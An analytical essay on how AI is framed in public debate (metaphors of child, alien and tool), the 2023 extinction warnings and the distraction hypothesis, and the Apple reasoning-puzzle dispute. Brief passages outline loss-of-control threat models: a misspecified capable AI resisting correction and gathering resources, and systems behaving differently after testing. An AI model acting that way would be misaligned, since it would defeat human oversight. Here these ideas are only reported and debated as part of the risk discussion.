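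That exemption is evidence against the charge that the company was using the law to crush small rivals, although a large company can benefit from regulation in other ways. Clark's requests were fairly modest. He wanted the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor their products' effects on mental health and child safety, and publish details about systems that pursue the wrong goals. In his reply, Sacks discussed Clark's motives and the effect of state laws, but did not address whether AI systems are unpredictable. Clark had also questioned motives, saying that some people, whom he did not name, were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI was just a tool.

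### Age and kinship

People who call a chatbot a newborn mainly mean that it is at an early stage and will grow, while those who call it an alien mean that its mind is unlike ours. A chatbot could be both young and foreign. Hinton combined the two ideas in 2025 when he compared AI to a cute tiger cub, whose owner should worry unless he can be sure it won't want to kill him when it grows up. Two years earlier he had said it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't noticed because the aliens spoke such good English.

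YES! Magazine's *How Do We Meet the AI Moment?* (2023) reports that Lemoine likened LaMDA to a young child and also came to see it as an "alien intelligence" or "hive mind". Amodei applies the language of age to humanity instead. He opens *The Adolescence of Technology* with a film scene in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence".

A third description, that AI is a tool, implies that a chatbot is not a being of any kind, whether child or alien. The table lists what a listener would naturally infer from each description.

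| | Child | Alien | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Immaturity, which teaching will correct | Signs of unfamiliar thinking, hard to foresee | Defects or misuse |
| Future ability | Growth to adult level, perhaps further | No human ceiling and no familiar order of development | Whatever makers can build and users can apply |
| Motives | Innocent at first, then shaped by upbringing | Unknown, perhaps indifferent to people | None of its own |
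| Responsibility | Makers answer as parents do, and less as it matures | Uncertain, since makers may say they couldn't foresee its actions | Makers, sellers and users |
| Policy | Careful training, patience, perhaps protection for the AI | Testing, containment, slower development | Safety standards, liability, rules for particular uses |

Several of the AI professionals Anthis and colleagues interviewed used the image of AI as a tool to move responsibility elsewhere, although that image ought to make responsibility clear. One salesman said that a computer is only as biased as the data people put into it. Another interviewee, called Paul in the study, had served on an international organisation's AI ethics committee that broke up without agreeing on any standard. He said the other members were frustrated that they couldn't make AI "somehow be a moral agent", while he thought the person who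 gave the order was to blame. Calling an AI agent "rogue" in an incident report similarly draws attention away from whoever gave the agent its task and its access.

In policy, grand images of AI tend to appear in speeches and preambles. Bory and colleagues cite a 2021 draft from a European Parliament committee that suggested thinking of AI as a fifth element after air, earth, water and fire. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is much drier, defining AI as a "machine-based system" and listing high-risk uses, including education, access to public services and border control. Bory and colleagues see this as a general pattern, but they support it with selected documents and did not count how often it occurs.

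### How well the images fit the way models are made

Developers build a language model by training it to predict text. Suppose a passage in the training text reads "The kettle is boiling", and the model has reached the word "is". It gives every possible next word a probability, and the training procedure computes a penalty from the probability p that it gave to the word that actually follows:

penalty = −ln p

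If the model gave "boiling" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.61. The procedure uses backpropagation to adjust the weights slightly, making "boiling" more likely in that position. If the probability later reaches 0.4, the penalty falls to about 0.92. Developers repeat this over trillions of words, then train the model further on example answers, human preferences and tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that runs correctly.

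Clark is right, then, that nobody writes a model's abilities into it line by line, and Turing's phrase about the ignorant teacher fits modern developers well. But being hard to predict doesn't make something a creature. In the same paper, Turing described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another. He defied anyone to predict its next answer from its earlier ones, yet the program used only a thousand units of storage, and no one would call it a mind. Ordinary products can also be hard to explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain.

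Chatbots learn from human writing, which counts against the image of them as aliens. A chatbot can discuss jealousy or table manners because people have written about them, and its prejudices are often recognisably human. But learning from human writing doesn't guarantee that a model works internally as a human does. It has no body or family, and it was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and shaped by penalties like the one above. Further training on tasks with checkable answers can also reward methods that no person wrote down.

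Saying that AI "will grow up" wrongly suggests that a chatbot learns from each day's experience as a child does. The weights of a finished model normally stay fixed however many people talk to it. Some chatbots store notes about their users, but making a model substantially better takes more training, which a company has to decide on and pay for.

Comparing chatbots to children also tempts people to give a model a mental age. Psychologists introduced this measure for children. A child has a mental age of eight if she does as well on a set of tests as a typical eight-year-old. The measure is useful because children's abilities tend to develop together. Language models' abilities are much more uneven. The International AI Safety Report calls them "jagged".

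A model might match a thirty-year-old in vocabulary, a twenty-five-year-old in algebra and a five-year-old in following a picture story. Its average mental age would be twenty, which is wrong for all three skills. An employer who relied on that average would trust it with the picture story and underestimate its vocabulary. Lemoine had the same problem describing LaMDA. The NZ Herald reported that after some 500 hours of conversation he compared it to a child of seven or eight, and also called it the most intelligent person he had ever talked to.

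### Models as culture and as normal technology

In 2020 Jennifer Chubb and her colleagues asked 25 scholars which stories about AI people usually tell. The scholars complained that AI appeared either as a threat or as the answer to everything, and that stories about everyday uses such as cleaning and gardening were missing (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022, *Expert views about missing AI narratives*). The study records the scholars' impressions and doesn't count actual stories. Two publications from 2025 tried to offer less dramatic accounts of AI.

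The first was an article in Science by the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans, who also co-wrote *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They argued that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Each of these lets people use information that other people have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though it cannot think. Similarly, a language model reorganises what millions of people have written, and asking whether it is an intelligent agent is a bit like asking whether a library is one.

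This account explains why the model sounds human and has many voices, which the other images leave puzzling. Many people wrote its material. The account also raises questions that people tend to neglect when they talk of aliens, such as who gets paid for the writing and who checks the summary. It doesn't imply that AI is safe. Farrell and Shalizi had written in 2023 that people have lived for centuries with shoggoths, meaning markets and bureaucracies, which nobody fully controls and which can do great damage.

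Gopnik studies how children learn, which qualified her to question the image of chatbots as children. In an experiment published in 2023, she and two colleagues asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. They could choose a ruler, which people associate with compasses, a teapot, which has a round base, or a stove, which was irrelevant. Even young children usually chose the useful object on problems like this, and they did better than the language models of the time. The researchers suggested that children discover new things by exploring the world, while the models mostly pass on what people have already said. Models have improved a lot since then, so the scores are out of date, but the difference between learning from text and learning from the world is still worth testing.

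The cultural account is less convincing for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. Unlike a library, an agent can run code as well as supply it. People usually think about agents in terms of their goals, and doing so often helps predict what an AI agent will do next, even if it can also be described as a cultural technology with tools attached.

The second publication was the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean of the same general kind as electricity, not unimportant. They use the title phrase to describe AI today, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

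Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction on the difference between inventing something and putting it to use. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to rearrange buildings and jobs around them. They expect AI to spread similarly slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples, a sepsis prediction program, looked good in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Slow adoption would give people time to notice failures and write rules.

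They expect control to come from familiar engineering methods that do not require the AI to love us, such as limiting what a system can access, monitoring it and building in ways to shut it off. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving computer security, than keep powerful models in a few hands, because concentrating a technology creates its own dangers.

The disagreement with Clark is mostly about the prediction. Someone can accept that today's AI is a tool and still expect future systems to find ways round their controls, as the program with the boat found a way round the race. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that testing can catch a badly chosen reward before anyone gives the system much power. That is true only if companies test properly and systems behave the same way after testing as during it, and Clark's remarks about situational awareness are a reason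 to doubt the second condition. His claim that people who don't believe in the creature are "guaranteed to lose" is still unjustified, because an engineer who thinks of AI as a dangerous machine can take the same precautions.

### What studies of metaphor have found

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), by Pranav Khadpe and colleagues, tested whether a comparison can change how people judge a chatbot. The 260 participants in the main study read a description that likened a chatbot to, for example, a toddler or a trained professional, and then used what they thought was that chatbot. Hidden human operators wrote the replies without knowing which description each participant had read.

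People who expected less competence rated the chatbot more favourably and were more willing to use it again. A second study confirmed that people were less willing to adopt it as the description promised more competence. In a third, people who had only read descriptions preferred to try the chatbots described as warm and highly competent. An impressive description may therefore attract customers who are then disappointed, while a chatbot described as a "toddler" gets credit for doing better than expected.

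The experiment supports a causal conclusion because the researchers chose the descriptions and kept the service at the same human standard. However, it took place before ChatGPT, and none of the descriptions presented the assistant as an alien. It also measured how much people liked using a travel assistant, not whether they thought AI was dangerous.

For *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI over twelve months from a nationally representative sample of Americans, who chose their own comparisons. They sorted the metaphors into twenty common types and used language models to score how human, warm and competent each one made AI sound. Over the year, the human-likeness score rose by 34 per cent and the warmth score by 41 per cent.

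The metaphors and their scores together accounted for about 21 per cent of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18 per cent of the variation in their willingness to adopt it. That is a substantial correlation for answers to one open question, but it doesn't establish the cause. Calling AI a friend may make people trust it, people may call it a friend because they already trust it, or a good experience with a chatbot may lead to both.

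*Method, Mind, and Morality* is broader but less precise. Anthis and colleagues analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, using a program that groups words with related meanings into topics. They also conducted 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals, in 2021 and 2023. When discussing what an AI system is, the professionals mostly placed it somewhere on a range from tool to coworker. One called the coworker idea "a marketing ploy", and another was willing to call a chatbot "an early proto-entity". Because the professionals came from LinkedIn events and a single researcher coded the interviews, the results indicate the range of opinion but not how common each opinion is.

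The paper did not measure whether frames have any effect, but it suggests how a warning might backfire. People can easily shorten "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" to "Superintelligence is coming", which may attract investors. The paper cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most persistent advocates of slowing AI down, was critical in the decision to start the company.

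## The 2023 extinction warnings and the charge of distraction

In 2023 two short public statements took the idea that AI could wipe out humanity from specialist circles into general politics. Critics already suspected that such warnings served as advertising too. They also argued that talk of extinction lowers concern about immediate harms, those AI causes now or will cause very soon, such as bias, misinformation and job loss. This second charge, the distraction hypothesis, is a claim about what people think and what governments do, so it can be true or false whether or not AI ever threatens human survival.

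### What the signatories asked for

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other work on AI would continue.

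The signatories also asked for new regulators, ways to identify machine-made material, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and help with economic disruption. The four dangers they listed were propaganda, the loss of jobs, machines that might replace us, and the loss of control of civilisation.

By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures, and the total later passed 31,000. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Elon Musk and Yuval Noah Harari also signed, as did the economist Daron Acemoglu and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models.

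The letter's boldest factual claim was that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". It cited a Microsoft paper on GPT-4 and OpenAI's own technical report. Both companies had a stake in the product, and outsiders couldn't inspect the training data to see whether it contained the test questions. "General tasks" is also vague. Nobody outside the companies could fully check the claim, which gives some support to the charge of criti-hype against newspapers that repeated it. The case for audits was less open to this criticism, since an unpredictable system may need auditing even if it can't compete with a person.

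The second statement was a single sentence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, announced that hundreds of experts and public figures agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It compared this task with preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the one-sentence extinction warning, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed it. None of the three executives appears in the Future of Life Institute's list of the pause letter's most prominent signatories, and the warning they did sign required no particular action from them.

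In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers said that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that they had kept the statement short in an attempt to "open up discussion". The Center for AI Safety also called it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks.

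The sentence gives no probability and makes no claim about any existing system, so it is hard to call hype. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is easier to challenge, because both have killed people, while the case for extinction by AI rests mostly on arguments about systems that nobody had built in 2023.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out two such arguments, one of which concerns misuse and accidents. Researchers had already shown that a system for designing medicines could generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, and a similar system might help someone design a pathogen.

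The other is about loss of control. The boat that circled for points instead of finishing its race had a badly specified goal. A far more capable machine with the same fault would have reason to keep itself running and to gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. It might therefore resist correction. If it could also keep improving its own intelligence, people might be unable to stop it.

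### The case that the warnings distract

Two weeks before the extinction statement came out, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to notice "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". They pointed out that experts had been warning about AI's present risks for years.

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda and colleagues pick out two complaints in it. The first is that doomsday talk encourages nations to race each other, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The philosopher Huw Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes the editors' comparison of the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand".

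Alex Hanna, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made the most detailed case, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They wrote that management software was helping employers underpay workers, and that contractors were doing repetitive and often traumatic work labelling the material that keeps chatbots polite. In their view, companies used "pseudoscientific research reports" to turn regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. Their example was a meeting with President Biden in summer 2023, where AI executives made voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender called toothless.

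Under this argument, a sincere warning could help the industry as much as a cynical one. Lawmakers have limited time, so attention to future risks can delay rules on present ones. A rule against biased hiring software would cost the software's makers money this year, whereas a promise to guard against a future superintelligence costs them little and makes their current products sound powerful. Lawmakers who worry about superintelligence will also want advice from people who understand it, and many of those people work for the companies.

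Critics were still making the charge in 2026. Bender repeated it to the BBC that May, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). A month earlier, in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasted AI companies with cigarette makers, who defended themselves by casting doubt on evidence of harm. He argued that AI executives instead draw attention to future harm. He noted that a European Commission document from 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement and then praised the voluntary American rules. By his account, she pushed a few months later to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

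The order of events fits Kayser-Bril's story but doesn't prove it, because companies had plenty of ordinary commercial reasons to lobby against the Act. The final Act still regulated present-day uses of AI. He makes a stronger point when he notes that none of the executives who signed the pause letter paused their own AI development.

Swoboda and colleagues tested the causal claims behind the argument. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused this. ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry. Extra investment also wouldn't have to distract anyone, since some of it could pay for work on current problems. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, so he had an interest in the answer. The objection is still sound, because the critics had shown at most that the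 warnings and the investment came at the same time.

Hanna and Bender's account of the technology is weaker than their list of harms. They compared chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give one of twenty stock answers whatever the question. Chatbots in 2023 made many mistakes, but they could turn a plain request into a short working program. The comparison understated what chatbots could do, much as the phrase "human-competitive at general tasks" overstated it. The harms Hanna and Bender listed, such as wrongful arrests, are just as serious if the software is capable.

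*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the day after the extinction statement, argued that if the industry leaders who signed it believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut their data centres and hand everything over to governments. An executive could answer that the danger is further off, but that would make the matter less urgent. An executive could also answer that rivals would carry on regardless, but that is a reason to ask for a law that binds everyone, which the statement did not do.

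### "Big bang, low bar"

Within weeks of the Nature editorial, Price and Connelly (2023) had drafted a reply, *Nature and the Machines*, which Price later developed into *Big bang, low bar*. Price had helped found a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge and had signed the pause letter, so he was part of the dispute. His argument is about managing risk in general, and he says it takes no side on how dangerous AI is.

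His principle is that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms already work this way. They treat many people for suspected heart attacks who turn out to be fine, because sending one real case home could be fatal. Criminal courts instead risk acquitting guilty people, because the error they most want to avoid is convicting an innocent person.

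Price gives no formula, but a standard one captures the idea. Let p be the probability of a disaster, L the number of lives it would cost, and c the smallest expected loss worth attending to. The disaster deserves attention if

p × L ≥ c

which means that p must be at least c ÷ L. The larger L is, the lower this bar becomes. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, it killed seven people. Human extinction would kill about eight billion, roughly 1.1 billion times as many, so the bar for taking it seriously is about 1.1 billion times lower.

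Price uses the Challenger space shuttle disaster to show what happens when managers dismiss a warning. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' rubber seals, argued for hours that the seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but when the physicist Richard Feynman later asked NASA engineers, they estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

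For AI, Price suggests a stricter comparison with commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and, he assumes, about three serious accidents a year:

100,000 × 365 = 36,500,000 flights a year

3 ÷ 36,500,000 ≈ 0.00000008, or about 1 in 12 million

Price rounds this to 1 in 10 million and offers it as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that could threaten the species. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median estimate of the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction was 5 per cent. That is 500,000 times Price's limit, and it would still be 500 times the limit if the researchers had overestimated the danger a thousandfold.

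The aviation figure is less exact than it looks because it is a risk per flight, and it isn't obvious what counts as a flight for AI. It could be each new model, each year of development, or the whole project of building human-level AI. Measured per year, aviation fails Price's test, since serious accidents happen every year. The aviation figure also comes from millions of flights, while the 5 per cent summarises opinions about something that has never happened.

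Price replies that the difference is one of degree. The Challenger's engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and when a decision can't wait, people have to work with the rough judgements of experts. That is reasonable, but the Thiokol engineers had data on how their seals behaved in the cold, while the AI researchers were estimating the behaviour of machines that didn't yet exist.

Another objection is known as Pascal's mugging. Suppose an unarmed stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic powers to kill ten trillion people if you refuse. You think there is a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth. Refusing would then mean ten expected deaths, so you should apparently hand over the wallet. If you hesitate, he can name a bigger number. A principle that lets huge losses outweigh tiny probabilities therefore seems to let anyone manipulate us by describing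 a bad enough outcome.

Price accepts that the worry is reasonable in general, and says that any practical answer must consider the expertise of the people giving the warning. But he thinks the worry doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. This answers the mugging objection, since a 5 per cent chance of disaster is worth discussing even if the loss isn't enormous. It leaves open whether 5 per cent is a good estimate, which many of the critics dispute.

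Price's principle counts against Nature's headline. The editors would have needed strong grounds for thinking extinction extremely unlikely before they could safely stop talking about it, and objecting to who benefits from the subject doesn't provide those grounds. The principle doesn't count against working on bias or wrongful arrests, which are already happening. Price wants regulators to deal with both kinds of risk, though he admits that money and time are limited. Experiments could test whether concern about one reduces concern about the other.

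### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800 people. Nobody took part twice. All three experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they couldn't change them to fit the results.

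The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

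The main analysis used three ratings. "Capability" was how likely people thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a particular problem. "Likelihood" was whether they thought the problem would happen within ten years, and "impact" was how significant they thought it would be if it did. The first study measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they added separate questions in the second study and used all three in the third.

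The table gives the effect of the existential headlines on each rating. The adjusted p-value accounts for the 69 hypotheses tested. Without the adjustment, the usual 5 per cent threshold would have produced three or four false positives on average, even if every effect had been zero.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
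| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
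| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

As one would expect, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk. On the five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, or about 6 to 7 per cent of the scale's range. The effects on immediate harms were mixed. In Study 1, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, whereas distraction would have lowered those ratings.

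The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The fall covers just under 5 per cent of the ten-point scale. Its adjusted p-value narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05, which is not enough reason to dismiss it. But the larger Study 3 used the same question and found a rise of 0.11. That study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.29 either way, so its result is compatible with a true fall of 0.1 but not with one of 0.4.

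In the body of their article, Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more accurate than the flat claim in their title that the narratives do not distract. Hoes similarly qualifies the claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

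Study 3 also compared the risks directly. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both about the same, which is odd when one includes human extinction and the other job losses and biased software. But a scale that stops at ten has no room for a difference of billions of lives, and some people may also have found extinction too remote to judge.

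The experiments have other limits. Reading five headlines takes a minute or two and can't reproduce the effect of months of news coverage. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and although the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology, they may differ from the public in other ways. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas legislators have limited time and must choose which risks to address. The article doesn't report whether headlines about immediate harms made people less worried about extinction.

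As of October 2026, no other team appears to have repeated the experiments. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a longer exposure. This was a talk and debate at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Nate Soares co-wrote. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20 per cent lowered it.

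This suggests that an evening of argument can change newcomers' minds, at least in the short term. But there was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and the survey covered only existential risk. A few more questions about bias and job losses would have made it a small test of whether talk of existential risk distracts people from those problems.

The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action. It argues that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms such as lost jobs. If that is right, the warnings may not hold most people's attention enough to distract them.

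### Lawmakers' attention

When Hoes and Gilardi's article came out, Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He added that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments weren't the reason. He distinguished the opinions of individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi had studied, from the influence of campaign groups on policy, and thought that the fear of distraction had not come true for either. He said that since Biden's executive order of October 2023, people working on AI safety and on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

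Biden's order is a good example. He issued it five months after the extinction statement, and it covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of very powerful models. Funding for work on present harms also continued that summer. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years. One foundation's decision is weak evidence, especially as grants can take months to arrange.

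The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the critics' account better. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered subjects such as democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said they didn't mean to play down other harms, which they thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle better. That division is sensible if those bodies and governments do the work, but ministers and journalists still spent two days mainly on the more speculative dangers.

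*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, says that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against a simple form of distraction in individuals. It says they leave open the institutional question of what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review contrasts their results with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI leave out documented harms.

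*Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by AI committees in US states with research papers on how people use computers. Misinformation appeared in 44 per cent of the committee reports and 46 per cent of the papers. AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human values appeared in 48 per cent of the papers but in none of the committee reports. Counting mentions is a rough way to measure attention, and state committees may have left the largest dangers to the federal government. But if talk of extinction had distracted these legislators, some of their reports should have mentioned it.

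## GPT-5 and the dispute over AI denialism

In the summer of 2025, the public argument about AI turned from the dangers people had warned of in 2023 to how much AI systems could do and whether they were still improving. In June, researchers at Apple published a paper suggesting that the newest models could not reason reliably. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, and many users were disappointed. By the end of the year, people who thought AI was still advancing quickly were calling the doubters "denialists".

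### Apple's puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working at length before they answer. The Apple team used four puzzles instead of standard mathematics tests, which are a poor way to judge such models because the questions may have been in the training data. The team could make the puzzles harder one step at a time, and a program checked every move.

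The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless his own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers and restacking blocks.

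Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as their reasoning counterparts or better, and wrote less. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored almost zero. As the reasoning models approached that size, they began to write shorter reasoning, although they were still well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

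The failures were also uneven. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The team suspected that the model's training data contained few examples of River Crossing. They concluded that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but acknowledged that puzzles are a narrow sample of reasoning.

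The paper's title was less cautious than its conclusion and spread more widely. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) reports that The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal covered the original paper, and that some critics took it as proof that the models were mere "stochastic parrots". Emily Bender and her co-authors had made that phrase famous in 2021, using it to describe programs that string likely words together without understanding them.

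### The objections

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and thanked Anthropic's Claude Opus for doing most of the writing. His best objection was that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The Apple team had tested such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

He also argued that long answers exceeded the models' output limit. A move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and the models could write at most 64,000. The longest answer that fits is the one for twelve disks, which takes 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens; thirteen disks need 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens. But most models failed before nine disks, and the answer for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. An earlier version of Lawsen's paper had put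 the limit at around seven disks, assuming that models repeated the whole list of moves at every step. When readers corrected him, he argued instead that models were choosing to stop early, and cited one that had stopped "to avoid making this too long".

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen disks. They nearly always succeeded, though he admitted that he had run too few trials for a firm result. This shows less than he claimed, because the program is a standard exercise for programming students and a model could have memorized it.

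The Apple team revised their paper, dropping Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs, but kept their conclusion. They pointed out that with eight disks, the first wrong move usually came at about the fortieth of 255, long before the model could run out of space. Other critics had blamed the randomness in how models pick words. The team switched it off for one model, DeepSeek-R1, which then failed at eight disks rather than nine.

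Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that the length of the answer could not explain a failure, but the model still struggled at around eight disks. On River Crossing, once they had removed the impossible cases, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. A four-seat boat makes the puzzle simple even with many pairs, because two pairs can keep crossing and one pair rowing back until everyone is over. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where few sequences of moves work.

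Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and the Apple team were right that the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi for some reason other than a lack of space.

### How small errors add up

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, proposed that the models knew what to do and slipped while doing it. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing t steps is

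pᵗ

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would solve the Tower of Hanoi in 73 per cent of attempts with five disks, 8 per cent with eight disks, and about one attempt in 29,000 with ten. Its accuracy would seem to collapse even though it was just as reliable at the thousandth step as at the first.

The same formula gives the length of task, H, that the model completes half the time:

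H = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases H from 69 steps to 693. This improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show in a test of short questions, but it lets the model finish a job ten times as long.

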